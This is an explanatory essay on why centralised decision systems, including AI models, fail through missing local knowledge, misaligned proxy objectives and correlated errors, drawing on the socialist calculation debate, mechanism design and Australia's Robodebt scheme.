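# How large centralised AI decision systems fail: missing information, misaligned objectives and concentrated error

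## What a centralised decision system is and the three ways it can fail

A centralised decision system is one model, rule or planner that settles many decisions that separate people or organisations could have made. Examples include a tax authority's single matching rule for every family's records, a single state office that sets prices, and a company's chatbot that advises hundreds of millions of people. The system's principal is the person or body it decides for. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made these systems more common, because a trained model costs little to run on each new case, whereas a clerk, doctor or recruiter has to spend time on it.

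How centralised a decision system is depends on who decides, how many decisions depend on the system and who can overrule it. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a guide for company boards, describes how authority shifts when a bank automates its lending. Before automation, the board sets a strategy, managers write rules, and front-line staff apply them, using their judgement where the rules don't cover a case. After automation, managers give developers an objective, the developers train a model on past repayments, and the model's estimate of the chance of repayment determines whether the loan is approved. Front-line staff no longer have any discretion, and authority over each loan lies with the people who chose the objective and the data, who may never meet a borrower.

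People can have the formal power to overrule a system but little ability to use it. NarxCare, an American system that hospitals and pharmacies use to spot patients who may be hiding an opioid addiction, leaves the prescription to the doctor. But its maker does not clearly disclose its algorithms, so a doctor who sees a warning has little basis for challenging it. Caetano and colleagues cite a finding that a fifth of the system's mistaken flags fell on cancer patients, who see many specialists for good reason. Doctors who cannot tell why a patient was flagged will often defer to the system, which makes it about as centralised as if they had no say.

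### Owners, vendors and users

In the simplest centralised system, one organisation makes every decision in its field. For example, a benefits agency writes the rule, applies it to every claimant and is responsible for the result, and claimants have no other agency to turn to.

In other cases, one vendor serves many organisations. Each employer or hospital keeps formal authority over its decisions, but they all use the same product to make them. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) explains that this happens because few decision-makers have the resources to build their own systems. The result is algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or very similar ones. The opposite is polyculture, in which they rely on different ones. A monoculture can arise without anyone choosing it, and an employer may not know which of its rivals bought the same product.

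One model can also serve many users who are each free to ignore it. A chatbot, for example, determines a decision only to the extent that people act on its answers. Businesses build on such models too. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a study of how to insure AI systems that act on their own, that three providers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) account for over 80% of deployments. They also argue that a fault at one provider would not reach everybody, because each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses and most developers keep a rival's model ready as a backup.

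These arrangements differ in who can notice a fault. A single owner receives all the complaints and can switch the system off. When a vendor serves a hundred employers, the complaints go to different employers, and each sees only a few odd cases.

### Missing information, misaligned objectives, concentrated error

A system can fail because it lacks information that others hold. In 2025 the British tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), stopped child benefit for families whose travel records suggested they had emigrated, though some had never boarded the flight. A system can also fail because it pursues something other than what its principal wants. For example, a grocer's marketing model built to maximise sales may promote only unhealthy food. Finally, one fault can repeat wherever the system is in use. In January 2016 Google sent out a software update that reportedly drained the batteries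 of many Nest thermostats, and households lost control of their heating in midwinter.

The child benefit scheme had a reasonable aim, which was to stop paying people who had left the country. What it lacked was local knowledge, the facts about particular people, places and moments that those on the spot have and central records lack. One family had turned back because their child had a seizure at the departure gate, as The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* recounts. Of about 23,800 families whose payments stopped, HMRC had wrongly suspended some 13,700, while about 9,600 proved ineligible. (Another article by the same outlet, *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation*, puts the wrongly suspended at more than 17,000.)

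The grocer's model is the reverse case. It could have a perfect record of every purchase and still promote the wrong food, and better data would only make it more effective at doing so. The fault is in the proxy objective, the measurable quantity that the system maximises in place of what its principal wants. Caetano and colleagues suggest capping how much unhealthy food the campaign may promote, which adds no information about customers.

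A rough way to tell these two failures apart is to give the system the missing fact and see whether its decisions improve. Chanda and Banerjee (2022), in *Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures*, classify failures in a similar order, looking for an error in a system's processing only after ruling out an error in its inputs. Some cases are hard to classify this way. A model from the mid-1990s rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because fewer of them died, but fewer died because hospitals had always admitted them at once and watched them closely. It seems fair to call the extra care a missing fact, but also fair to put the fault in the design, as Caetano and colleagues do, because the model predicted what happens to patients when doctors needed to know what to do with them.

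Concentrated error means many wrong decisions that come from one fault, and it concerns how far a mistake spreads, whatever its cause. A clerk who relies too heavily on flight bookings wrongs only the families on one desk, while a national rule with the same weakness wrongs every family with that kind of record. The fault can also be a wrong aim, or a software error with no change of aim, as happened at Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites. On 18 November 2025 a change to database permissions there doubled the size of a file that the company's bot detector needs. Cloudflare's systems then sent the file to every machine in the network, according to an account by its chief executive that Willison (2025) reproduces. Much of the traffic failed. ilert's *Postmortem Library* reports that on an older version of the software every visitor received a bot score of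 zero, so websites with rules based on that score treated real people as bots.

### A million decisions with a 1% error rate

Suppose a million decisions each have a 1% chance of error, and the errors are independent, so that one clerk's slip makes no other slip more likely. The expected number of errors is 10,000. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how far results stray from that number, is the square root of 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 100. Almost every such batch will contain between 9,700 and 10,300 errors.

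Now suppose a single system makes all million decisions. It has a 1% chance of containing a fault that makes every decision wrong, and otherwise it makes no mistakes. The expected number of errors is still 10,000, but there is a 99% chance of no errors and a 1% chance of a million. The standard deviation is about 99,500.

Real systems lie in between, and a general formula covers them. Write N for the number of decisions, p for the chance that any one of them is wrong, and r for the correlation between errors in any two decisions (zero if they are independent, one if they always fail together). The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, has two parts. Each decision contributes its own variance, p(1 − p), and there are N of these. Each decision also shares some variation with every other, which adds r p(1 − p) for each of N(N − 1) ordered pairs. The sum is

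variance = N p(1 − p) [1 + (N − 1) r]

Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, derives a version of the formula in which the correlation can differ from pair to pair, and the result depends only on the average correlation. Dividing N by the term in square brackets gives the number of independent decisions whose error rate would vary by the same amount.

| Correlation r | Expected errors | Standard deviation | Equivalent independent decisions |
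|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | about 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | about 1,000 | about 9,900 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | about 9,950 | about 100 |
| 1 | 10,000 | about 99,500 | 1 |

Over a million decisions, a correlation of r = 0.01 between errors makes the standard deviation of the error count a hundred times larger than with independent errors. A system has exactly this correlation if it normally errs in 0.9% of cases but has a 1% chance of carrying a fault that raises the rate to 10.9%. Of every hundred such systems, about 99 would make around 9,000 errors each and one would make around 109,000. With independent errors, the observed error rate gets closer to 1% as decisions accumulate, but at r = 0.01 its standard deviation stays near one percentage point however many decisions there are.

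But the top row of the table makes decentralised decisions look better than they are, because people share habits of judgement. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, cite research finding that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a non-native accent. A thousand managers with the same prejudice make correlated errors even without software. Errors are therefore positively correlated in both centralised and decentralised systems. We need to compare the two correlations, but nobody in this literature seems to have good estimates of both for the same set of decisions.

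### When the average misleads

The average error rate is 1% in every row, so comparing systems by that figure shows no difference between them. A track record can mislead even more. Of a hundred systems with the all-or-nothing fault, ninety-nine will have a spotless history, which can't be used to predict how the remaining one behaves. In this extreme case, checking a single decision is enough to expose the fault if it exists. Faults that affect only one unusual kind of case are harder to find, because a tester has to think of that kind of case.

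Whether the spread matters depends on how harm adds up. If each error does the same damage regardless of how many others occur, expected harm is identical in all four rows, and concentration gives no reason to prefer one system to another unless the principal dislikes risk for its own sake. If harm instead grows with the square of the number of errors, expected harm is about twice as great at r = 0.01 as under independence, and a hundred times as great at r = 1. The single system would then break even only if the chance of its fault were one in 10,000 instead of one in a hundred. The square is only an illustration, but harm does sometimes grow disproportionately. Trout and colleagues argue that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars in output if insurers then withdrew their cover in a rush, as they did with terrorism cover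 after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Limited capacity for repair is one reason for such growth. Imagine an appeals office that can correct 15,000 errors a year. It can keep up with independent errors that arrive at 10,000 a year. The common fault gives it nothing to correct in most years, then 67 years of work at once. The child benefit scheme put a load of this kind on HMRC. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls from claimants in a first rollout of 23,794 enquiries. The scheme saved an estimated £60 million, against the £128 million that HMRC had first assumed. HMRC still put the return at 14 to 1, which is accurate for the scheme as a whole but gives very little information about the families.

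Irreversible loss is different because a good average over many years helps only those who survive to benefit from it. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) gives an insurance example with a 1% chance of a faulty model update that costs each customer $50,000. For a provider with 100,000 customers, the expected cost is $50 million, but the loss if the fault occurs is $5 billion. A provider that had set aside only the expected cost would go bankrupt just when all its customers needed paying. Insurers reason in the same way. Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge* reports Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon as saying that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a thousand losses at once from a failure further up the supply chain.

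### What centralisation offers

Centralised systems also have advantages, and the most obvious is cost. A small employer or a rural hospital cannot build and test a good model, so without a shared one it may have to rely on a bad model or an overworked member of staff.

Another advantage is consistency, because two people with the same file get the same answer wherever and whenever they apply. Hedden and Raghavan write that many people doubt the promise that algorithms will reduce bias, but that greater consistency is certainly achievable. Caetano and colleagues, who are mostly critical of automated decisions, concede that human decisions often show bias and random variation, and that an organisation that doesn't measure its decisions may not know how good they are.

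A central system can also pool what separate deciders know. Hedden and Raghavan simulated a job market with 1,000 candidates whose true quality the firms could only estimate with some error. The firms hired worst when they all shared one estimate, better when each used its own, and best when they all used the average of every firm's estimates. That average is an ensemble, several models whose outputs combine into one decision, and it is as centralised as the single shared estimate. The result supports pooling information more than picking one supplier. However, someone has to pay to produce the separate estimates, and Hedden and Raghavan are unsure that pooling them is feasible in practice. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) had already proved, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even when it is more accurate than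 the alternative for any one user.

A centralised system is also easier to audit. If one ranking determines who gets hired, an investigator who suspects discrimination can examine that ranking. If ninety firms each use their own algorithm, the outcome also depends on how the rankings interact and which firm hires first, and each algorithm may look acceptable on its own.

Once somebody has found a fault, a single correction can reach every user, whereas retraining a thousand managers takes years and some will not change. Trout and colleagues note that researchers have found exploitable flaws in widely used models and that patches quickly followed. They regard quick patching as an underrated reason for optimism about shared AI systems. However, the route that delivers corrections can also deliver faults. Cloudflare's bot detector received a new file every five minutes to keep up with new threats,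 and for part of that November morning its machines alternated between good files and bad ones.

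## Planning an economy: can a central system gather what people know?

A centrally planned economy is the largest centralised decision system anyone has tried to build. One authority decides what every factory makes and which materials it gets, whereas in a market economy the owners of separate firms decide. In the socialist calculation debate, economists have argued for a century over whether a central authority could know enough to decide well. The debate began in Vienna after the First World War, when Otto Neurath argued that the war had proved planning feasible and that an economy might even manage without money, as Lynne Kiesling recounts in Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*. AI has reopened the debate because planners now have far more computing power and more detailed records.

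### No market, no price for a machine

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) granted for the sake of argument that the state knows exactly which consumer goods people want most. He also allowed that people may swap their rations, such as soft drinks for beer, and use money to do so. His objection concerned production goods, meaning machines, coal, steel and everything else that firms use to make other things. Because the state owns all of them, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no prices.

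His example is a new railway. It would make transport cheaper, but building it would use iron, coal, machines and many hours of work. The planner has to compare the savings with the resources used, and cannot add tons of iron to hours of labour without a common unit. Market prices provide that unit. The price of iron reflects what its other users would pay for it, so a builder who pays that price takes account of what they give up, which economists call the opportunity cost. A socialist state could still order the railway, but it would have only a vague estimate of whether the railway was worth building.

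Some socialists proposed counting hours of labour instead. Mises answered with an example of two products that each take ten hours to make, including the time spent producing their raw material. The first uses two units of this material, which is scarce, and the second uses one. An accountant who counts hours would still value the products equally.

He conceded only that planners would have nothing to calculate in an economy where nothing ever changed, because they could keep the arrangements they had inherited from the last market. He thought no real economy could be like that.

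### A planning board that sets prices

Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, credited Mises with forcing socialists to take the problem seriously, but replied in 1936 that prices for production goods need not come from trade between private owners. A Central Planning Board would announce a price for every input. Managers of state enterprises would treat these prices as fixed, choose the cheapest method of production, and expand output until one more unit cost as much as its price. The board would then raise the price of anything in shortage and lower the price of anything in surplus. Lange assumed that these corrections would eventually make supply and demand match everywhere.

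In his 1967 essay *The Computer and the Market*, Lange wrote that the planning board no longer needed trial and error because a computer could solve the equations "in less than a second". The market, he wrote, now looked like a computing device from before electronics. But he also cautioned that some economic processes may involve too many goods for any computer, and that planners would have to check their forecasts of consumer demand against what people bought. According to Kowalik (1987), in *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society*, Lange decided against a second edition of his original study in 1945 because his views had moved so far from it. Kowalik thinks the most obvious explanation for this change is that Lange had come to favour a mixed economy with a full market.

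### Knowledge that no central record contains

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, conceded that a planner who had all the relevant facts would face only a problem of logic. But nobody ever has them all, because they are scattered among millions of people in pieces that sometimes contradict each other. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half-empty, and a foreman knows which machine is standing idle. Similarly, in the child benefit case, the family that turned back at the departure gate knew it had not travelled, but HMRC did not. Later economists add that some of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can use it but cannot fully put it into words.

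Hayek argued that central planners cannot get local knowledge from statistics, because statisticians produce totals by ignoring small differences in location and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. The facts also go out of date. Factories keep running because managers make new arrangements every day, for example by finding another supplier when the usual one fails to deliver.

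Hayek used tin to illustrate how prices can coordinate an economy without a central planner. Suppose a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a valuable new use for the metal. Either way its price rises, and thousands of firms use less of it or switch to substitutes, though hardly any of them need to know why the price rose.

These arguments involve four separate obstacles for a planner: computing a plan from the facts, collecting the facts, getting people to report them truthfully, and finding out what nobody will know until somebody tries it. AI helps much more with some of these than with others.

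### Computing the plan

The basic calculation is easy to state. Suppose a ton of steel takes half a ton of coal to make, a ton of coal takes a tenth of a ton of steel, and final users want 95 tons of steel. The planner must order 100 tons of steel and 50 tons of coal, because the mines will use up five tons of the steel. For many goods, economists write

x = Ax + d

where x lists the total output of each good, d lists what final users want, and the table A records how much of each good goes into making every other. A computer solves this for x.

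The difficulty in planning an economy used to be the amount of calculation. Yuri Maltsev, a former economist at the Soviet Academy of Sciences, writes in his foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises, which is hostile to Soviet planning, that the Soviet government set 22 million prices. He recalls a colleague's joke that even computers would need 30,000 years to finish a fully checked plan for the following year.

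Modern computers handle large tables easily. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, compared a planner with a simulated market in artificial economies of 150 sectors and 140 firms. On a score combining eleven kinds of harm, from unmet demand to pollution, the planner averaged 0.10 and the market 0.31, with lower scores being better. But Fernández Salguero warns that the design favoured the planner. The program gave the planner the table A, which the market's firms did not use, and in a typical run about 40% of sectors had no firm. The simulation does establish that a computer can work out a plan once it has the facts, but Hayek had already granted that.

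*A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) proves that no algorithm can determine, for every possible economy and policy goal, whether some allocation of resources achieves the goal. This rules out only a method that works for every conceivable economy and goal. A planner has one economy to run and can settle for a good enough plan, much as firms in a market do with their own decisions. More capable AI would probably remove most of the computing obstacle to planning.

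### Turning local knowledge into records

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI also weakens the second obstacle, collecting the facts. It can read paper archives, learn skills from recordings of experts who could not have written those skills down, and find patterns that no person would notice. For example, Walmart's head office can now learn from till data that a customer is loyal to peppermint ice cream, which once only a local shopkeeper might have known.

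Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, for example a café chain and the managers of two cafés. Whoever owns a café controls its use. The parties first settle who will own the cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule that pays each party the average of what it adds to the groups it could join. Ownership affects effort because it determines what a party could still earn if the others walked away.

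Two numbers determine which arrangement is better. The first, λ, measures how much more a manager's extra effort yields when headquarters directs both cafés together (λ = 1 means no gain). The second, α, is the share of that effort's yield with headquarters and one café that the manager could get from the café alone. Write V for the yield with headquarters and one café. Apart from a term that is the same under both arrangements, a manager's reward for extra effort is

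- λV/6 if headquarters owns the cafés
- V/6 + αV/2 if the managers own them

The first is larger when λ > 1 + 3α. This condition is enough to make central ownership better, because headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the cafés. If a manager working alone could get a fifth of the yield, joint direction would have to raise the yield by more than 60% to meet this condition.

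The result changes if a café is useless without knowledge of its neighbourhood that only its manager can have. When headquarters bargains with one manager, owning the other café then adds nothing, so λ drops out and local ownership is always better. This is a formal version of Hayek's conclusion. But if AI turns that knowledge into a record that headquarters can own, headquarters can acquire it along with the café, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

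Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add a limit on attention. With N cafés, of which headquarters can keep track of only K, central ownership is better if

λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

For 100 cafés and α = 0.2, λ has to exceed about 12 if headquarters can follow ten cafés, 2.4 if it can follow fifty, and 1.2 if it can follow them all. AI raises K, the number of cafés headquarters can follow, so the two economists expect larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They also warn that political power may become concentrated as a result.

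The model doesn't settle whether AI will move knowledge to headquarters or to local sites. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that a franchise's headquarters has plenty of tacit knowledge about marketing and supply chains, while a manual already sets out many of the local decisions. If AI lets a café owner forecast demand as well as head office does, the owner may no longer need the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI could decentralise decisions by the same logic, but still expect centralisation where the cafés depend heavily on one another. Goldfarb also questions drawing conclusions about command economies from a model of one firm. The doubt seems justified, since the model takes the value of the firm's output as given, and Mises thought a planner could not find such values.

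Some facts will escape any record. In *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, Martinelli imagines a planner who knows that Sarah needs a car for her commute and how much money she has, but not that the local mechanic is her uncle and would give her a discount. Better AI would probably leave fewer such gaps. It could infer from Sarah's messages that the mechanic is her uncle, if she let the planner read them. So the second obstacle depends partly on how much surveillance people will accept, not only on how capable the model is.

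### Two factories and a planner

In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, knowledge that AI can record reaches headquarters intact. A planner who has to ask people for what they know faces the third obstacle, because they may gain by misreporting it.

Suppose a planner needs 120 units from two factories, North and South. At North the first unit costs £1 to make, the second £2, and so on. At South the first costs £2, the second £4, and so on. Making q units therefore costs about q²/2 pounds at North and q² pounds at South. Only the managers know these costs. In the cheapest plan, North makes 80 units and South makes 40. The last unit then costs £80 at both factories, so shifting production either way would raise the total. North spends about £3,200 and South about £1,600, for a total of about £4,800.

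The planner sends both managers a questionnaire, works out the cheapest plan from their answers, and gives each factory a budget equal to its reported cost. An honest manager breaks even. If North's manager claims that every unit costs twice as much as it does, the factories look identical and the planner orders 60 units from each. North receives £3,600 for work that costs £1,800, and its manager can keep the difference or use it to run the factory less carefully. The true cost of the 120 units rises to £5,400, because South now makes units that North could make more cheaply. South's manager has the same reason to exaggerate. The more one manager exaggerates, the higher the other's most profitable claim, so the claims escalate until the planner stops believing them. According to Maltsev, Soviet planners created a similar incentive by setting an enterprise's profit as a percentage of its costs.

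Now suppose the planner drops the questionnaire, offers £80 a unit, and lets the managers keep whatever remains after costs. North makes 80 units, because the 81st would cost more than £80, and South makes 40, without either manager reporting anything. If North's manager acts as though costs were double, North makes only 40 units and its profit falls from £3,200 to £2,400. The price gives managers a reason to act on what they know, whereas the questionnaire let them profit from describing it falsely.

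A price also works when costs change. If a breakdown doubles South's costs, South makes only 20 units at £80, and the planner is 20 short. If the planner raises the price to £96, North makes 96 units and South makes 24. North's manager increases output without hearing about the breakdown, just as Hayek's tin users need not hear about the mine.

But the planner has to find the right price, and Lange's trial and error gives the managers another way to cheat. If North's manager knows that the price will rise until output reaches 120 units, they can again act as though North's costs were double. The price then has to rise to £120, each factory makes 60 units, and North earns £5,400. A real market with two suppliers has the same weakness, and the usual remedy is more competition. With 500 factories of each kind and an order for 60,000 units, one northern manager who tried this would raise the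 price by about five pence and earn about £800 less than by acting honestly.

Planners can also get honest answers to a questionnaire by using Groves mechanisms, which Fernández Salguero describes. Each participant's payment reflects the effect of its report on everyone else. Here the planner would pay North the amount its output saves South. South would spend £14,400 making all 120 units but spends £1,600 making 40, so North receives £12,800 and keeps £9,600 after its own costs. If North reported double its true costs, it would keep only £9,000.

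| How the planner pays North | North's gain if honest | North's gain if it feigns double costs |
|---|---|---|
| Budget equal to reported cost | £0 | £1,800 |
| Fixed price of £80 | £3,200 | £2,400 |
| Price that rises until output reaches 120 | £3,200 | £5,400 |
| Payment equal to what North saves at South | £9,600 | £9,000 |

Getting honest reports through the last method is expensive. The planner pays the two factories £16,800 for work that costs them £4,800, and if the managers agree to double their claims, the payments double. The method also assumes that managers care only about money.

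More capable AI does not change a manager's motive to lie, but it can reduce the opportunities. Meters on machines can replace some of the manager's reports, and a model trained on data from thousands of factories can flag implausible claims. Hayek objected in 1940 that Lange's board would need an army of controllers to check the managers' calculations, as Jacek Kochanowicz explains in an introduction to Mises. AI could do much of that checking cheaply. However, managers can use AI too, and they will learn what the meters record. *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem* (Zou, 2025) lists getting people to reveal information truthfully and preventing them from gaming metrics among the problems that AI planning would still face.

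### Facts that nobody has yet

The fourth obstacle, which would remain even if everyone were honest, is that some of the information does not exist yet. In a 2023 article for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu stressed that Hayek was writing about how an economy adapts to change, and so about creating information as well as using it. For example, a planner cannot look up how many people would buy a new kind of washing machine, because somebody has to build it and offer it for sale first. In a market, anyone who can raise the money may try this. Investors bear the loss if the product fails, and competitors copy it if it succeeds.

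Martinelli tries to use this to prove that no AI could ever plan an economy. He distinguishes reactive agents, such as chess programs, which find ways to reach goals set by others, from proactive agents, such as entrepreneurs, who set new goals. He argues that governments and AI systems can only be reactive because their goals come from their members, developers or users. He concludes that planning by either would remove the people who keep an economy up to date.

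The proof assumes, in a footnote, that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with the full range of human abilities) is impossible. Anyone who rejects that assumption can reject the conclusion. The distinction is also less clear than it seems, because Martinelli's entrepreneurs all pursue profit and set new goals as ways of making it. An AI told to make a profit could do the same. Anthropic let a language model make every key decision for a small online shop in 2025, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that it lost money and made some comically bad choices. But that was an early trial, and newer models have long since surpassed the one it used.

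Still, an AI that was good at business would not by itself justify central planning, because a thousand competing firms could use it too. The advantage of separate firms is that they can act on different guesses. A planner that relies on one model will tend to act on the same guess everywhere, and if that guess is wrong, nobody will have tried the alternative. The planner could fund rival experiments, but it would then have to judge which of them had been worth the machines and materials they used, and for that it needs the prices that Mises said it would lack.

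*The Algorithmic Calculation Problem*, a 2026 preprint, argues that an AI could not supply those prices. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, learn patterns from data that markets have produced. According to the preprint, they cannot produce opportunity costs without a market, because people reveal those costs only by bidding against each other. The argument is plausible, and it fits Mises's concession about an unchanging economy. A model trained on this year's prices might set sensible prices next year, but if it replaced the market, its information would become more outdated with every change in tastes or technology. The preprint's data do not test this argument, since they concern which of 127 AI companies survived.

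Kiesling argues in Knowledge Problem that opportunity costs depend on people's own judgements of what matters to them, so a machine can process the data those judgements produce but cannot calculate without them. Thinking Machines, an AI company, agrees with the general conclusion. It said in July 2026 that planning fails because of the nature of productive knowledge, not for lack of intelligence. The economics blogger DBx (2026) quotes the statement with approval.

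More capable AI could reduce the number of experiments an economy needs by predicting which will fail. Zou objects that prediction is not discovery. This objection is convincing for a product nobody has imagined, but less so for a new flavour of ice cream, where past sales are probably a good guide. So AI would reduce this obstacle to central planning but not remove it.

AI could also make the planner's information problem worse. The Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarises a model by Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar in which people who study a question for their own purposes also add to what everyone knows. When AI agents do this work for them, people have less reason to study the question, and society's stock of useful general knowledge may gradually disappear. A planner that relied on such agents would deplete one of its own sources of information.

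### When the planner knows enough

All four obstacles concern a planner who wants to serve the population. Acemoglu's Project Syndicate article argues that lack of information was not the problem in the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. Stalin knew enough, and he used what he knew to take as much grain from the region as possible. Better data or a faster computer would have helped him take more. His objective was misaligned with the interests of the people who starved, and more capable AI would make a planner with such an objective more dangerous.

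### Planning inside large firms

Large companies already plan centrally on a large scale. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe how, in the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to head office by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide which items each store would stock and in what quantities. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and now have over 40%. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research finding that firms that invest heavily in information technology tend to grow larger.

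These firms are good evidence that a central system can collect information and compute with it. One head office can follow sales in thousands of shops and act on them, which many readers of Hayek in 1945 would have thought impossible. The firms also provide some evidence that a central system can get honest reports, because tills record sales even when a shop's manager would prefer to misreport them. The growth in concentration is weaker evidence, because mergers account for part of it and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves say that past trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do.

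The firms prove much less about Mises's original problem. In 1920 he noted that the branches of a big enterprise can keep separate accounts only because outside markets set the prices of what they use. Walmart buys from manufacturers who can sell to others, pays wages that have to compete with other employers' wages, and serves customers who can shop elsewhere. If head office plans badly, the company loses money and its rivals expand. If Walmart bought every supplier and every rival, it would still have its computers, but the prices in its accounts would be ones it had set itself. In Mises's example, a socialist coal syndicate supplies a socialist iron syndicate, and no real price can form between them because both have the same owner.

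Zou takes a similar view of AI and expects it to improve planning within firms and governments as long as competitive markets surround them. Nobody knows how large a firm could grow before the prices around it stopped being a useful guide. Walmart has evidently not reached that size, but we cannot infer the limit from its success.

Markets may not stay decentralised either. Acemoglu pointed out in his Project Syndicate article that AI development was then led by Google and Microsoft, whose business was centralising information. He added that much of humanity might end up getting its information from the same model. He concluded that anyone who accepts Hayek's case for decentralisation may now need to support regulation, which Hayek's followers have usually opposed.

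## Australia's Robodebt: averaged income and false debts

Under the Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the Australian government demanded that hundreds of thousands of people repay welfare benefits. A computer applied a fixed rule written by officials, with no machine learning, and the main calculation was a division. It was still a centralised decision system, because one procedure settled cases that officers used to examine one at a time. Each case depended on when in the year the person had earned their income, and the system lacked that information.

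Australian law bases welfare benefits on a person's actual income in each fortnight, so that help arrives when people need it. Someone who earns well for six months and then loses their job qualifies straight away, whatever their total income for the year. But the tax office had only the income figures that employers reported, and an employer could report a single figure for the whole year.

### From a tax record to a debt

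A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, investigated the scheme. It published its findings in the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview, which describes the procedure:

1. The Department of Human Services obtained the income that a person's employers had reported to the tax office for a past year.
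2. A computer compared this with the earnings the person had declared while on benefit.
3. If the two differed, the department sent a letter telling the person to go online and explain.
4. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference, or agreed with the employer's figure, the computer divided that figure equally among the fortnights in the period the employer had given.
5. For every fortnight on benefit in which this average was above the amount a person may earn before benefit falls, the computer recorded an overpayment.
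6. The department demanded the total, often with a 10% penalty. It could deduct the money from current benefits, take it from a tax refund or send in debt collectors.

At the fourth step, people could end up with false debts by answering honestly. Many confirmed the annual figure because it was correct, and nobody warned them that the department would then spread it over fortnights in which they had not worked.

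Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, at A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses the job and spends the second half on benefit, correctly reporting no income. The employer gives the whole year as the period of employment. Dividing A$26,000 by 26 gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 without any work. If benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight, the computer calculates an overpayment of 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 over 13 fortnights. The 10% penalty brings the demand to A$6,435, even though the person owes nothing.

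Now compare a second person, who earns A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, claims benefit for the second half and hides the earnings.

| | Worked half the year | Worked all year and hid it |
|---|---|---|
| Income in the tax record | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| Earnings declared while on benefit | A$0 | A$0 |
| Average per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Debt according to averaging | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |
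| True debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The department's records for these two people are identical, so no calculation using those records could tell them apart. A machine-learning model with the same records could at best have estimated how many people with such records were of each kind.

Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady earnings, but many people on benefits have earnings that vary. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed the scheme's data for the commission, explains in Austaxpolicy that the method doesn't work for people without standard full-time hours. It is especially bad for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, Whiteford warned about this in 2017, but thought at the time that the government could not possibly be doing it.

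### The burden of disproof

The department had matched its records against tax data for years before Robodebt, but a mismatch only started an inquiry. Each year, officers selected about 20,000 files with the strongest signs of overpayment. They checked each file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, required employers to supply details of individual payments. Robodebt reversed the burden of proof by requiring recipients to show that they did not owe a debt.

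There is a reasonable case for asking recipients when they worked, since they are the people most likely to know and a letter costs much less than an officer's time. But the procedure treated a missing reply as sufficient evidence that someone had received too much benefit. This was poor evidence, because the department was writing about periods several years in the past, often to old addresses or to online accounts that people had stopped checking. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

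People who did reply needed payslips from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business. Staff had left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online, and the debt notices did not explain how the computer had calculated the debt. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week. Its officers had once reviewed about that many files in a year.

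### What the government took and what it repaid

Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, a Federal Court judgment, gives the totals. The Commonwealth, Australia's federal government, unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, and recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. (The commission's figures are slightly lower.)

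These totals cover unlawful debts, not all of which were false. Some people had received too much, and the settlement has a category for those whose debt, once staff had recalculated it properly, was at least as large as the sum the government had taken. The figure of 433,000 people therefore includes some who did owe money.

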